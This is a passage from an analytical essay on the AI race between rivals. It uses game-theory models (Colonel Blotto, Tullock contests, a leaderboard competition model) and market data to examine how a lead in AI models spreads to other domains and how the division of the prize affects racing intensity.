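Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so work that improves coding also improves mathematics. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Scores rise together in both worlds, but a lead in one skill converts into a lead in another without extra investment only in the deep world. Epoch AI treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent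 world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Benchmarks test only models, so factor analysis of their results doesn't cover chips, electricity, factories or military adoption. Its findings are therefore compatible with Kahl's. The factor analysis suggests that frontier models can often be treated as one domain, with cyber operations and long agentic tasks as possible exceptions, but a country can lead in that domain and still trail in robotics.

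### How a software lead could spread

The strongest argument that a lead in models can quickly produce leads in other domains is that AI can automate AI research. A developer with better models could use them to build still better ones, then apply those to chip design, robotics and weapons. Frontier labs already use their own models to speed up work on the next generation, which Rhodium Group describes as an early form of this process. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* considers an extreme case, in which a superintelligent system neutralises a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example through cyberattacks. A lead in models would then give its holder an enormous military advantage.

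Even a short lead could matter if progress sped up. If automation makes research ten times faster and the follower reaches that stage three months after the leader, the leader will by then have made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Three months is a sixth of the 18 months that labs in Gan's baseline need to reach superhuman research.

Automated research would make the software lead larger, but it would not necessarily raise the conversion rate, γ. A small extension of the earlier catch-up formula, not a published result, separates the two effects. One rival leads by a in software and trails by b in robotics. If its software lead grows at a continuous rate g and the other rival does not respond, it draws level in robotics after

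T = ln(1 + gb/(γa))/g years.

With a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, the time needed falls from 15 years with a constant software lead to about 3.5 years if that lead doubles every year. So a rapidly growing software lead could spread to other domains even at a low conversion rate.

The result depends heavily on how long the software lead keeps doubling. In this example, the lead has to grow to more than eleven times its original size. If it doubles once and then stops growing, catching up takes about 7.8 years. Delays do less harm while the lead keeps growing. If the leader must spend three years building factories before its software affects robotics, and its lead doubles every year throughout, catching up takes about 4.2 years, because the lead is already eight times its original size when the factories open. If the lead doubles only once, the same delay raises the time from 7.8 years to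 10.5.

Researchers could watch for the growth this argument depends on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale, partly to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities from automated research. The scale would show whether software progress was speeding up, but researchers would need a separate measure of whether the gains were reaching factories or armies.

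### What slows conversion

Physical industries take time to build. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open. JPMorganChase's researchers expect no Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to threaten the Dutch market leader for at least a decade. Better AI might shorten these timelines by improving designs and planning, but mines and factories would still need permits, equipment and construction crews. A software lead of a few months is short by comparison, unless the leader can widen or sustain it.

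A lead in one domain can also convert poorly into a lead in another when a third input is scarce. China's expected electricity supply in 2030 could run data centres with a capacity of 280 gigawatts if they used American hardware. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power, which reduces the equivalent capacity to about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match the United States, if China had the chips. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2027 range from 1.2 million to more than 6 million, and a shortage of advanced memory could hold production below that. Until chips are plentiful, more electricity adds little to China's computing power.

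Rivals can also gain from a leader's technology, so a growing lead in one domain can coincide with a shrinking lead in the domain it feeds. US firms spent five times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, yet the gap between their models narrowed. Rhodium Group attributes this to better Chinese algorithms, evasion of export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Computing power still seems to help, because Rhodium also credits the US advantage in infrastructure with preserving the American lead at the frontier. Without that advantage, Chinese models might have caught up.

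Military organisations add another delay. Kahl and Mitre say US national security agencies get no early access to the newest models, buy technology slowly and resist changing how they work. They think China can move commercial technology into its armed forces more quickly. If they are right, the same lead in models would be worth more to China than to the United States, and γ would differ between rivals as well as between domains.

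A lead in adoption could also help a country narrow a gap in frontier models. JPMorganChase argues that each use of a model produces data and feedback that help developers improve it. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that AI will give either the United States or China a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States also needs more power, stronger manufacturing and wider use of AI at work, and that without these China may do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

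Cyber operations, which need no new factories, are the clearest case of a lead in general AI capability converting quickly into a lead in another domain. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came with two general-purpose models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Even here conversion seems incomplete. Most estimates put open models further behind in cyber than in general capability, and the two lags would be equal if general capability turned into cyber capability immediately and in full.

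### Estimating the conversion rate

None of these works estimates γ directly, and their evidence doesn't support one value for every pair of domains. The rate is probably high from frontier models to cyber operations, but probably close to zero from frontier models to mining or electricity over a race of two or three years. Robotics is the hardest case to estimate, since better models can quickly improve a robot's control software but cannot supply its motors, magnets and chips. In the earlier example, the software leader needed a γ of at least 0.15 to catch up within five years. Current evidence cannot show whether the real rate from models to robotics is that high.

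A researcher could start by measuring gaps in two domains over several years. If a rival leads by 0.4 in models and its deficit in robotics shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 in a year, the simplest estimate is

γ = (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25.

But laggards often catch up by copying, whatever their strengths elsewhere. If the deficit would have shrunk by 0.06 anyway, only 0.04 came from the lead in models, and γ falls to 0.1. Investment causes a similar problem, because a rich company that spends heavily on both models and robots will improve in both, even if neither helps the other. This is the contingent world again, but a simple correlation would make it look like conversion.

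The choice of units also makes leads hard to compare. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a scale can rank models correctly without having equal steps. A gain from 60% to 70% on a benchmark may be much easier than one from 85% to 95%. Stretching part of the scale would preserve the ranking but change the estimate of γ. Measuring gaps in months avoids part of this problem, but the number of months depends on how fast the leader was moving. Physical domains are easier to measure because researchers can count gigawatts, chips and installed robots.

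Sudden policy changes might give better estimates of how much computing power helps a country's AI models catch up. Kahl reports that in December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. If those sales sharply raise China's computing power, researchers could check whether its models then catch up faster. One change affecting one country would still be weak evidence, especially if Chinese developers improved their algorithms at the same time. Comparing many companies that gained or lost access to chips would give a firmer answer.

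Researchers would also need to know which models the leader kept to itself. When a company sells access to its best model, rivals can use it in their own robotics or cyber work, and the leader keeps only part of the benefit. A more capable internal model doesn't help rivals in this way, but it doesn't appear in public rankings. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score privately before any public release. If the true lead in models is 0.8 and the public lead is only 0.4, an estimate based on the public lead will put γ at twice its true value.

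## Whether rivals specialise or imitate each other

Rivals can change who leads in each domain by choosing where to invest. A state that is ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics could spend its next billion dollars on extending its lead or on catching up. If both rivals build on their strengths, they keep leading in different domains, whereas if both work on their weaknesses, their capabilities become more alike.

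The oldest model of this choice is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two players with fixed budgets divide them among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as much as possible in total. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) mentions research as one application. If the first company to develop a drug gets all the profits from it, each possible drug is a battlefield. In an AI race, the battlefields would be domains.

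### Why Blotto players randomise

Suppose two rivals each have a budget of 100 and compete in three equally valuable domains. If one is known to put 40 into models, 30 into chips and 30 into robotics, the other can spend nothing on models, put 50 each into chips and robotics, and win both. Any fixed plan has this weakness. The rivals therefore use mixed strategies, choosing at random among several plans so that their opponent cannot prepare for any one of them.

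With two domains, the solution can be worked out by hand. Suppose one side has 100 units to divide between the domains and the other has 70. The weaker side can never win both. If it puts x into the first domain, the stronger side wins both by putting in more than x but less than x + 30. The weaker side can put 0, 35 or 70 into the first domain with equal probability. No single plan wins both domains against more than one of these, so the weaker side wins a domain at least two-thirds of the time. The stronger side can put in 25, 50 or 75 with equal probability. At least one of these wins both domains whatever the weaker side does, so the stronger side wins both at least a third of the time. In equilibrium, therefore, the stronger side wins both domains a third of the time, and each side wins one the rest of the time.

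Larger games are much harder. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount that the two-battlefield solution dates from 1950, and that it took until 2006 for the economist Brian Roberson to solve the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable battlefields. If the weaker side has budget X and the stronger side Y, the weaker side's expected share of the battlefields is

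X/(2Y), provided that X/Y is between 2/n and 1,

where n is the number of battlefields. A side with 80% of its rival's budget therefore wins 40% of the domains on average, as long as there are at least three. In a single race that the larger budget always wins, the same side would win nothing.

The factor of one half comes from how the weaker side plays. It stays out of each domain 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it draws its spending from the same range as the stronger side and wins half of those contests, so it wins 40% overall. The formula does not cover cases with two domains and rivals with unequal budgets. In the example with budgets of 70 and 100, it would give the weaker side 35%, but that side's true share is 33%.

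The Blotto game therefore produces opposed leads even between rivals with identical abilities, but chance decides who leads where, and the leads might change if the rivals played again. The randomising also depends on secrecy, and a chip factory or a data centre is hard to hide. Paarporn and Marden analyse a version in which one side publicly commits part of its budget before the contest, and each side has to stay within its budget only on average. By their formula, a side with the same total budget as its rival wins half of the total value if it keeps everything flexible, 46% if it publicly commits half of its budget, and nothing if it commits all of it.

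### Head starts and cheaper progress

Real rivals don't start level or get the same results for the same money. Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, add both differences to the game. Player A wins a battlefield if

A's spending + p > q × B's spending,

where p is A's head start and q is the number of units of A's spending that one unit of B's is worth. A negative p is a head start for B. Both numbers can differ from one battlefield to the next.

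One of their examples has opposed head starts. Each side has a budget of 4 and a head start of 1 in two of the four domains, one worth 1 point and the other worth 2. Their formulas, with budgets balancing on average, give the following results:

| Domain | Average spending by the side with the head start | Average spending by its rival | Average lead afterwards | Chance that the head start holds |
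|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 point | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Worth 2 points | 1.125 | 1.875 | 0.25 | 53% |

Each side puts about two-thirds of its budget into the domains where it trails. This reduces an initial lead of 1 to an average of 0.5 in the less valuable domains and 0.25 in the more valuable ones. In this example, a lead in a domain prompts the rival to spend more there, especially if the domain is more valuable.

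An advantage in effectiveness lasts longer than a head start, because a rival can cancel a head start by spending enough once, but less effective spending puts it at a disadvantage on every unit it spends. Suppose nobody has a head start, all four domains are equally valuable, and each side's money goes twice as far as its rival's in two of them. Under the same formulas, both sides spend equally in every domain on average, and each wins 75% of the time where it is more effective. If its money goes five times as far, it wins 90% of the time.

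Kaźmierowski (2025), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, suggests that costs might differ between drug companies for reasons such as existing expertise, specialised equipment and partnerships with research institutions. AI developers probably differ in similar ways. A company with years of data from factory robots can improve its next robot more cheaply than one that has only trained language models.

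### Investment when a larger lead helps

In the Blotto game, winning a domain by a little is as good as winning it by a lot. The leaderboard model by Raman and colleagues makes the chance of winning rise smoothly with the lead. Each developer i chooses how much to invest in each of several capabilities, and its production function, F, turns the investments into capability levels θ. Its payoff is

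the average over rivals j of Σ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), minus c(total investment).

Here wₖ is the weight of capability k, σ converts a lead into a chance of winning a comparison, and c is the cost of investing. With the usual logistic formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a developer wins half of comparisons when level with its rival and 73% with a lead of 1.

An equilibrium with fixed plans exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough. For two developers and one capability with production function f, it is enough that

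−f″(x)/f′(x)² is greater than the largest value of σ″/σ′.

The left side measures how fast returns diminish, and the right side measures how sharply the reward for improvement can rise as a developer catches up. The right side equals 1 for the logistic formula. If f(x) = a ln(1 + x), the left side is 1/a, so an equilibrium exists when a is below 1. The general version of the condition also allows a = 1.

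If returns don't diminish and a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, there may be no such equilibrium. Two evenly matched developers would each want to invest slightly more than the other, while a developer far behind would do better by leapfrogging the leader. So no fixed plan is stable, as in Blotto.

Raman and colleagues measure the similarity of two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The profiles (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) have a similarity of about 0.88. This measure ignores overall level, so (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) count as identical even though the second developer is far ahead in both capabilities.

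If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they make the same investments and have the same capability profile. Near-identical production functions give near-identical profiles. If the functions and their slopes differ by at most ε, the developers' capabilities differ by at most a multiple of ε(1 + L/μ), where L is how strongly capability responds to investment and μ is how stable the equilibrium is. When μ is small, even a slight difference between the production functions could lead to quite different profiles.

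### Comparative advantage

A developer has a comparative advantage in the capability where it is most effective relative to its rival, even if the rival is better at everything. Raman and colleagues show that lasting differences of this kind can keep profiles apart. If two developers' marginal costs of capability differ by at least δ throughout the relevant range, their equilibrium capabilities differ by at least

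δ/(L(1 + ρ)),

where L now measures how quickly the marginal net cost of capability changes, and ρ how strongly developers react to one another. The result requires each developer to have a single, stable best response. It also guarantees only that the capabilities differ, which could mean that one developer is simply ahead. For the profiles to point in different directions, the gap must be too large for a difference in overall level to explain.

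In the first example, two developers specialise completely. Two capabilities have equal weight, and investing x in a capability produces ln(1 + x) for the developer that is good at it but a quarter as much for the other. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests 1 unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness, which gives profiles of (0.69, 0) and (0, 0.69).

Neither developer gains by changing its plan. A little more investment in its strength is worth ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. The factors are, in order, the weight of the capability, the effect of a small improvement on the chance of winning, and the capability gained per unit invested. The first investment in its weakness is worth ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36 per unit, half the cost.

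The leads depend on each developer's relative effectiveness in its weaker capability, which the example sets to a quarter. The results below come from a small extension of the example and are unpublished. Specialisation remains complete as long as each developer is at most half as effective in its weaker capability. At three-quarters, both invest in both capabilities and reach (0.77, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.77), so each developer's lead falls from 0.69 to 0.41. At equal effectiveness, both reach (0.81, 0.81) and neither leads.

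In these cases each developer is more effective than its rival in at least one capability. When every unit costs the same, a developer needs this advantage to lead in anything, because the more effective developer in a capability always invests more in it. With fixed budgets, a developer can lead without it. In another small extension, both developers have a budget of 2. One has an effectiveness of 1 in both capabilities, while the other has 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The profiles become about (0.65, 0.73) and (0.06, 0.94). The second developer leads in the second capability despite being less effective at both, because its rival spreads its budget more evenly. A poorer state or smaller company can sometimes keep a lead in this way, but only if its rival's resources are limited too.

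### Different technologies, nearly identical profiles

Comparative advantage doesn't always lead to different profiles. In a second example by Raman and colleagues, the two developers have very different technologies, but the second capability carries 65% of the weight. Each developer has two kinds of investment, and the table shows how effectively each kind raises each capability:

| Investment | Effect on capability 1 | Effect on capability 2 |
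|---|---|---|
| Developer 1, first kind | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Developer 1, second kind | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Developer 2, first kind | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Developer 2, second kind | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The two developers invest differently but build nearly the same product, because both respond to the same weights on the two capabilities. Developer 1 puts 0.545 into its second kind of investment, and developer 2 puts 0.518 into its first. Their resulting levels of capabilities 1 and 2 are (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), which have a similarity of 0.99999. Developer 2 is better than its rival at producing capability 1, but it produces almost none because capability 2 has more weight.

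Two states might both neglect robotics if they became convinced that frontier models would decide the race, even if one of them could build robots much more cheaply. They would have more reason to specialise if they valued the domains differently from each other, but the race model gives every developer the same weights for the domains.

### Catching up over time

Raman and colleagues also let investment build up over many periods, with each developer choosing what is best for it in the current period. They prove that every gap in every capability shrinks towards zero if returns to investment eventually vanish and developers' improvements are concentrated enough in the capabilities where they trail. The second condition holds, for example, if a trailing developer can always make progress at a rate related to the size of its gap.

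If both conditions hold, opposed leads eventually disappear along with all other leads. The conditions can fail when one developer keeps investing more or when differences in technology persist at large scale. For instance, a developer that cannot buy advanced chips may be far behind and have few ways to catch up.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with real competition using ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They studied eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and represented each developer by its highest-rated model at each date. They then removed overall developer strength and category difficulty from the ratings, leaving only each developer's relative strengths and weaknesses.

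Developers showed little sign of sharing one profile of strengths. The average similarity between their relative strengths was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 produced by shuffling developers at random within each category. Some developers did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations but weaker at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively good at following instructions and handling longer queries.

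Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. Such long runs would almost never occur by chance if the quarters were independent, but they are not, because one model can remain a developer's best for some time. Overall, the differences from average first grew and then shrank.

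These are relative strengths, so a developer can be relatively good at creative writing and still be behind the leader in it. The results are therefore good evidence that developers have different strengths, but weaker evidence that they lead in different domains.

Developers also improved most where they lagged. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, each additional 10 points of gap to the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next flagship model. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. Some of it could be due to noise, since a developer whose model was rated too low by chance would appear to trail and then to improve. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and a separate test on 116,257 comparisons suggested that noise alone would produce only about 1 point of improvement for each 10 points of gap.

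This pattern is not clear evidence of imitation. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rival's strength, they found no sign that a stronger rival led to more improvement. Developers seem to have been fixing their own weaknesses. The main analysis allows each developer a different average rate of improvement in each category. It therefore shows that unusually large gaps tend to close, but a developer's usual strengths and weaknesses may persist.

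The frontier became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. On the standard rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

Use of the models also spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. They found that the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is four when four developers are equally popular, but only about two when one has 70% of the traffic and the others have 10% each. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic, so customers mostly chose strong models, but not all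 the same one.

The data can't show that leaderboards caused any of this, and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use. The eight categories also all belong to one domain, frontier models, so they provide little evidence about whether a state will keep a lead in chips while its rival keeps one in robotics.

### How long opposed leads last

The models suggest that rivals keep leads in different domains only as long as the differences in cost or effectiveness behind those leads last. A head start alone gives the other developer a reason to spend more in that domain. In the extended leaderboard example, the leads disappear once both developers are equally effective at everything.

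Some real-world leads look more durable than others because they are harder to copy. China's strength in refining critical materials rests on plants and supply chains that other countries would need years to build. A better training method is much easier to copy, especially if a rival can train on the stronger model's answers. Export controls on chips help preserve the leader's advantage while they remain effective, because they keep a rival's costs high.

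The race itself can also change cost differences. If building robots makes a company better at building the next ones, a temporary lead could create a lasting cost advantage. The leaderboard model's analysis of catching up assumes instead that returns fall as investment accumulates, so it may underestimate how long leads last in industries where experience matters a lot.

The model by Raman and colleagues has no safety choice or shared hazard, so it can help predict which capabilities rivals will develop, but not how careful they will be or whether similar systems will have the same safety flaws.

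## How the division of the prize sets the intensity of the race

Rivals choose how much to invest as well as where. In the Colonel Blotto game each side's budget is fixed, but a company can raise more money, and a state can spend more, if the prize seems worth it. Contest theory, the part of game theory that studies how rivals spend resources to win a prize, has models that let investment vary. In these models each domain is a battle, the rivals fight all the battles at once, and the payoffs depend on how many each side wins. The same prize can lead rivals to invest heavily or lightly, depending on how it is divided.

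### From effort to victories

Most of these models use the Tullock contest success function, which the economist Gordon Tullock developed to study lobbying. If one rival puts effort x into a battle and the other puts in y, the rival that puts in x wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r is the discriminatory power, which measures how strongly relative effort affects the chance of winning. A rival that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent wins 59% of the time if r = 0.5, 67% if r = 1 and 80% if r = 2. When r is close to zero, the battle is almost a coin toss. As r grows without limit, the larger effort always wins, as in Blotto. Paarporn and Marden think r = 1 suits market competition and spending on cybersecurity, where extra investment always helps, but by a shrinking amount.

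Fan and colleagues combine n such battles with a prize worth 1 and a rule that gives each rival a share according to its number of victories. They first look for a pure equilibrium, in which neither rival randomises. In such an equilibrium, a rival puts the same effort into every battle:

effort per battle = r × p × (1 − p) × V/c.

Here p and 1 − p are the two rivals' chances of winning a battle, V is the expected gain in prize from one more victory, and c is the rival's cost per unit of effort.

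A rival adds effort to a battle until the benefit of another unit equals its cost, c. When its effort is x, a little more effort raises its chance of winning, p, by r × p × (1 − p)/x per unit. Winning is worth V, so the rival stops adding effort when r × p × (1 − p) × V/x = c. Solving for x gives the formula x = r × p × (1 − p) × V/c. Effort is highest when battles are close, because p(1 − p) peaks at p = 1/2.

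Both rivals face the same V, so they spend the same amount of money, and the one with lower costs gets more effort for it. Their chances of winning each battle depend only on r and the ratio of their costs. Under these assumptions, the prize rule affects how much the rivals spend but not their chances of winning a battle.

### Three battles under three prize rules

Suppose two equal rivals fight three battles, with r = 0.5 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Each wins a battle with probability p = 0.5, so r × p × (1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Each rival therefore puts 0.125V of effort into each battle, or 0.375V in total.

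If the rival with the most victories takes the whole prize, one more victory changes the result only when a rival wins exactly one of its other two battles. This happens half the time, so V = 0.5. Each rival puts 0.0625 into each battle, or 0.1875 in total.

If the prize is proportional to victories, each victory adds a third of the prize, whatever happens in the other two battles. V is then 1/3, effort per battle is about 0.042 and total effort is 0.125. A single contest for the whole prize gives the same total, because V is 1 and there is only one battle. Dividing a race into three domains therefore does not change total effort if the prize is proportional.

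Finally, suppose that the rivals share the prize equally unless one of them wins all three battles. A victory adds half of the prize if a rival loses its other two battles, because it avoids total defeat. It also adds half if the rival wins the other two, because it completes a clean sweep. Each case has a probability of 1/4, so

V = 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.25.

Under the equal split, each rival's effort is about 0.031 per battle and 0.094 in total, half as much as when the rival who wins the most battles takes the whole prize. Each rival expects to receive half of the prize under all three rules, so both are better off under rules that lead to less effort. After subtracting effort, each has 0.41 left under the equal split, 0.38 under the proportional rule and 0.31 under majority rule.

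Klumpp and Polborn (2005) had already solved the majority case for two equally strong candidates in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, which is mainly about elections held one after another but also considers elections held on the same day. With r = 0.5, a candidate's total effort rises from 0.125 for one battle to 0.188 for three, 0.234 for five and 0.308 for nine. Under a proportional rule, it would stay at 0.125 for any number of battles. If candidates shared the prize unless one won every battle, it would fall to about 0.063 with four battles, because a clean sweep becomes unlikely. More domains can therefore make a race more or less intense, depending on how the prize is divided.

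The ranking of the three rules also depends on how evenly matched the rivals are, and the equal split makes the race less intense only when they are fairly even. By the formula, V in a three-battle race is 2p(1 − p) under majority rule and half of p² + (1 − p)² under the equal split. Both equal 1/3, the proportional value, when the stronger rival wins about 79% of battles. Above that point the ranking reverses, and at 90%, V is 0.18 under majority rule and 0.41 under the equal split. The stronger rival is then almost certain to win a majority, so a single battle seldom changes the outcome under majority rule. Under the equal split, the rivals share the prize unless one wins every battle, so a single victory often saves the weaker rival from getting nothing.

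Effort also depends on the gap between complete victory and complete defeat. If each rival keeps a quarter of the prize even after complete defeat, only half of the prize is at stake, and effort halves under every rule. Roussel and colleagues use a similar quantity, W, for the size of the winner's advantage in their single contest, where a safe loser gets 1 − W. W plays the same role as enmity, e, in the standard model. A pledge such as the Windfall Clause could therefore slow a race without changing which domains count.

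### When no fixed level of effort is stable

The formula describes the only possible pure equilibrium, but there may not be one. Fan and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists for every prize rule of this type and every ratio of costs if

r ≤ 1/⌈n/2⌉,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of battles, rounded up. The limit is 1 for one or two battles, 1/2 for three or four, and 1/3 for five or six. The three-battle example is exactly at the limit. Above it, majority rule has no pure equilibrium if the rivals' costs differ enough.

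When there are many battles, a slight advantage in each makes winning a majority nearly certain. A rival with a 55% chance of winning each battle wins a majority of three about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If both rivals plan the same effort, each can gain a lot by adding a little effort to every battle, so neither plan is stable. For equal rivals under majority rule, Klumpp and Polborn find that pure equilibria exist for up to 23 battles when r = 0.5 but only up to five when r = 1. With more battles, the rivals randomise, and their combined spending equals the whole prize on average.

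When costs are unequal, the formula can fail because the weaker rival may prefer to give up. Take three battles with majority rule and r = 1, and suppose that effort costs the weaker rival twice as much. Under the formula, it wins each battle a third of the time and a majority 26% of the time. It would spend 0.30 to win an expected prize of 0.26, so it would do better by staying out. But if it always stayed out, the stronger rival would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker rival would then gain from a small effort. The weaker rival therefore has to randomise.

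Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, work out what happens beyond the bound, for any r up to 1. In the example just given, the weaker rival stays out about 23% of the time and otherwise competes at one fixed level. Under the same rule, a rival always competes unless its costs are at least about 1.55 times the other's.

Kuang and Lu also show that the equilibrium is unique for up to six battles. With seven or more, there can be several equilibria, or both rivals may randomise. The case of equal rivals under majority rule with r = 1 shows why. Under the formula, each would spend 15/32 of the prize with six battles and 35/64 with seven. Each expects to receive only half of the prize, so with seven battles each would spend more than it expects to receive.

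When a model has several equilibria, each rival's expected effort, prize and payoff are the same in all of them. The models can therefore predict average spending, although a rival's actual spending may vary a lot. In an AI race with a handful of domains, a laggard that sometimes competes and sometimes withdraws may be acting rationally.

### Prize rules when leads are opposed

In these papers, each rival has the same cost in every battle, so either one rival is stronger everywhere or they are equal everywhere. The total prize is also fixed, so if each rival wins one of two battles, each gets half, and equal rivals put in the same total effort as in a single contest. To study rivals that lead in different domains, a model has to let each rival's costs differ by domain and let a split outcome create or destroy value.

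The following example is a small extension of the published models. There are two domains, r = 0.5, and each rival pays 1 per unit of effort in its stronger domain and 4 in its weaker one. Winning both domains is worth 1, losing both is worth 0, and a split outcome is worth 1 − m, as before. Suppose that each rival wins its stronger domain with probability p. One more victory is then worth

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m in its stronger domain, and

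(1 − p)(1 − m) + pm in its weaker domain.

In the symmetric equilibrium, the results are:

| Split loss, m | Chance that each lead holds | Each rival's total spending | Share of spending on its stronger domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.080 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.111 | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.119 | 39% |

When m = 0, winning one domain is enough, so a split outcome satisfies both rivals and each specialises in defending the lead it already has. When m = 1, a rival needs both domains, so a split satisfies neither, and each puts most of its money into the domain where it is behind. Spending is about 50% higher than when m = 0, and both leads are less secure.

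The prospect of bargaining after a split can reduce spending during the race. In Clark and Konrad's patent contest, bargaining reduces the split loss m from 1 to 0.5. The same reduction here would lower each rival's spending only from 0.119 to 0.111, because most of the fall in spending comes as m drops below 0.5, where winning one domain is worth more than half of winning both.

### Which rule fits AI

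Commercial AI looks more like a divided prize than a single one. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, found OpenAI ahead in chatbots, knowledge management and customer support, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. Customers can buy from several developers instead of choosing one overall winner, and 81% of the companies surveyed used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

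Rivals also divide individual markets. In an August survey of the platforms companies use to build AI agents, 162 companies named a main platform, of which 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The consumer market is becoming less concentrated. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users in June but was losing ground to Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

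A divided market can still produce an intense race if customers switch quickly. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), in early December 2025 OpenAI led Anthropic 60/40 in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. By mid-March, Anthropic had over 73% of it. First-time buyers are only part of the market, so total shares must have moved less. But if small improvements in a model can win that many new customers, r is high. Under a proportional rule, equal rivals each put in a total of r/4, so raising r from 0.5 to 1 would double their effort even though the prize remained divided. Estimating r from the change in shares would require data on what each company spent to win those customers.

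A large customer can also choose a prize rule. Fan and colleagues describe how the US Air Force compared fighter engines from General Electric and Pratt & Whitney on four criteria, including capability and lifetime cost. It then gave General Electric 75% of its engine purchases for 1985 and Pratt & Whitney 25%. A government buying AI systems could divide its orders the same way. Fan and colleagues look for the rule that produces the most research effort, and find that a buyer should require a wider margin of victory for the full prize when the rivals are less equal. A government worried about racing would want less effort, so it would use the same calculations to find which rules to avoid.

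Military advantage may depend on several strengths at once, as in the earlier example of autonomous drones, and the split loss is then high. *Performance bundling in multi-dimensional competitions*, by Lu, Shen and Wang, finds that rewarding wins in more than one dimension together raises effort only if the players are similar enough. Otherwise, separate contests draw more effort. Two states with opposed leads could be evenly matched overall despite large gaps in each domain, and might therefore race harder for a bundled military prize than a strong state and a weak one would.

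The military prize is also uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more people. If it mainly spread those capabilities, the winner would gain less of an exclusive advantage, so rivals would have less reason to race.

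Some advocates of racing expect one domain to decide everything. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In the example with r = 0.5, each rival puts 0.125 of effort into a decisive domain. With a proportional prize over three domains, each rival's total effort is the same, but only about 0.042 goes into each domain. If the decisive domain is also the main source of the shared hazard, the most dangerous work therefore receives three times as much effort as it would under the proportional prize.

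Different rules for dividing the prize can apply to different rivals in the same race. Companies may compete for a divided market while their governments compete for a military advantage they expect to be indivisible. Government money and pressure could then make a company race harder than its market would justify. The evidence on market shares supports a divided commercial prize fairly well, but it is little help in judging how governments value a split prize.

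### How much the prize could affect speed

In Gan's numerical example of a commercial race, three labs each own a business that keeps its value whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize for commercial leadership. In the baseline, the prize is half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

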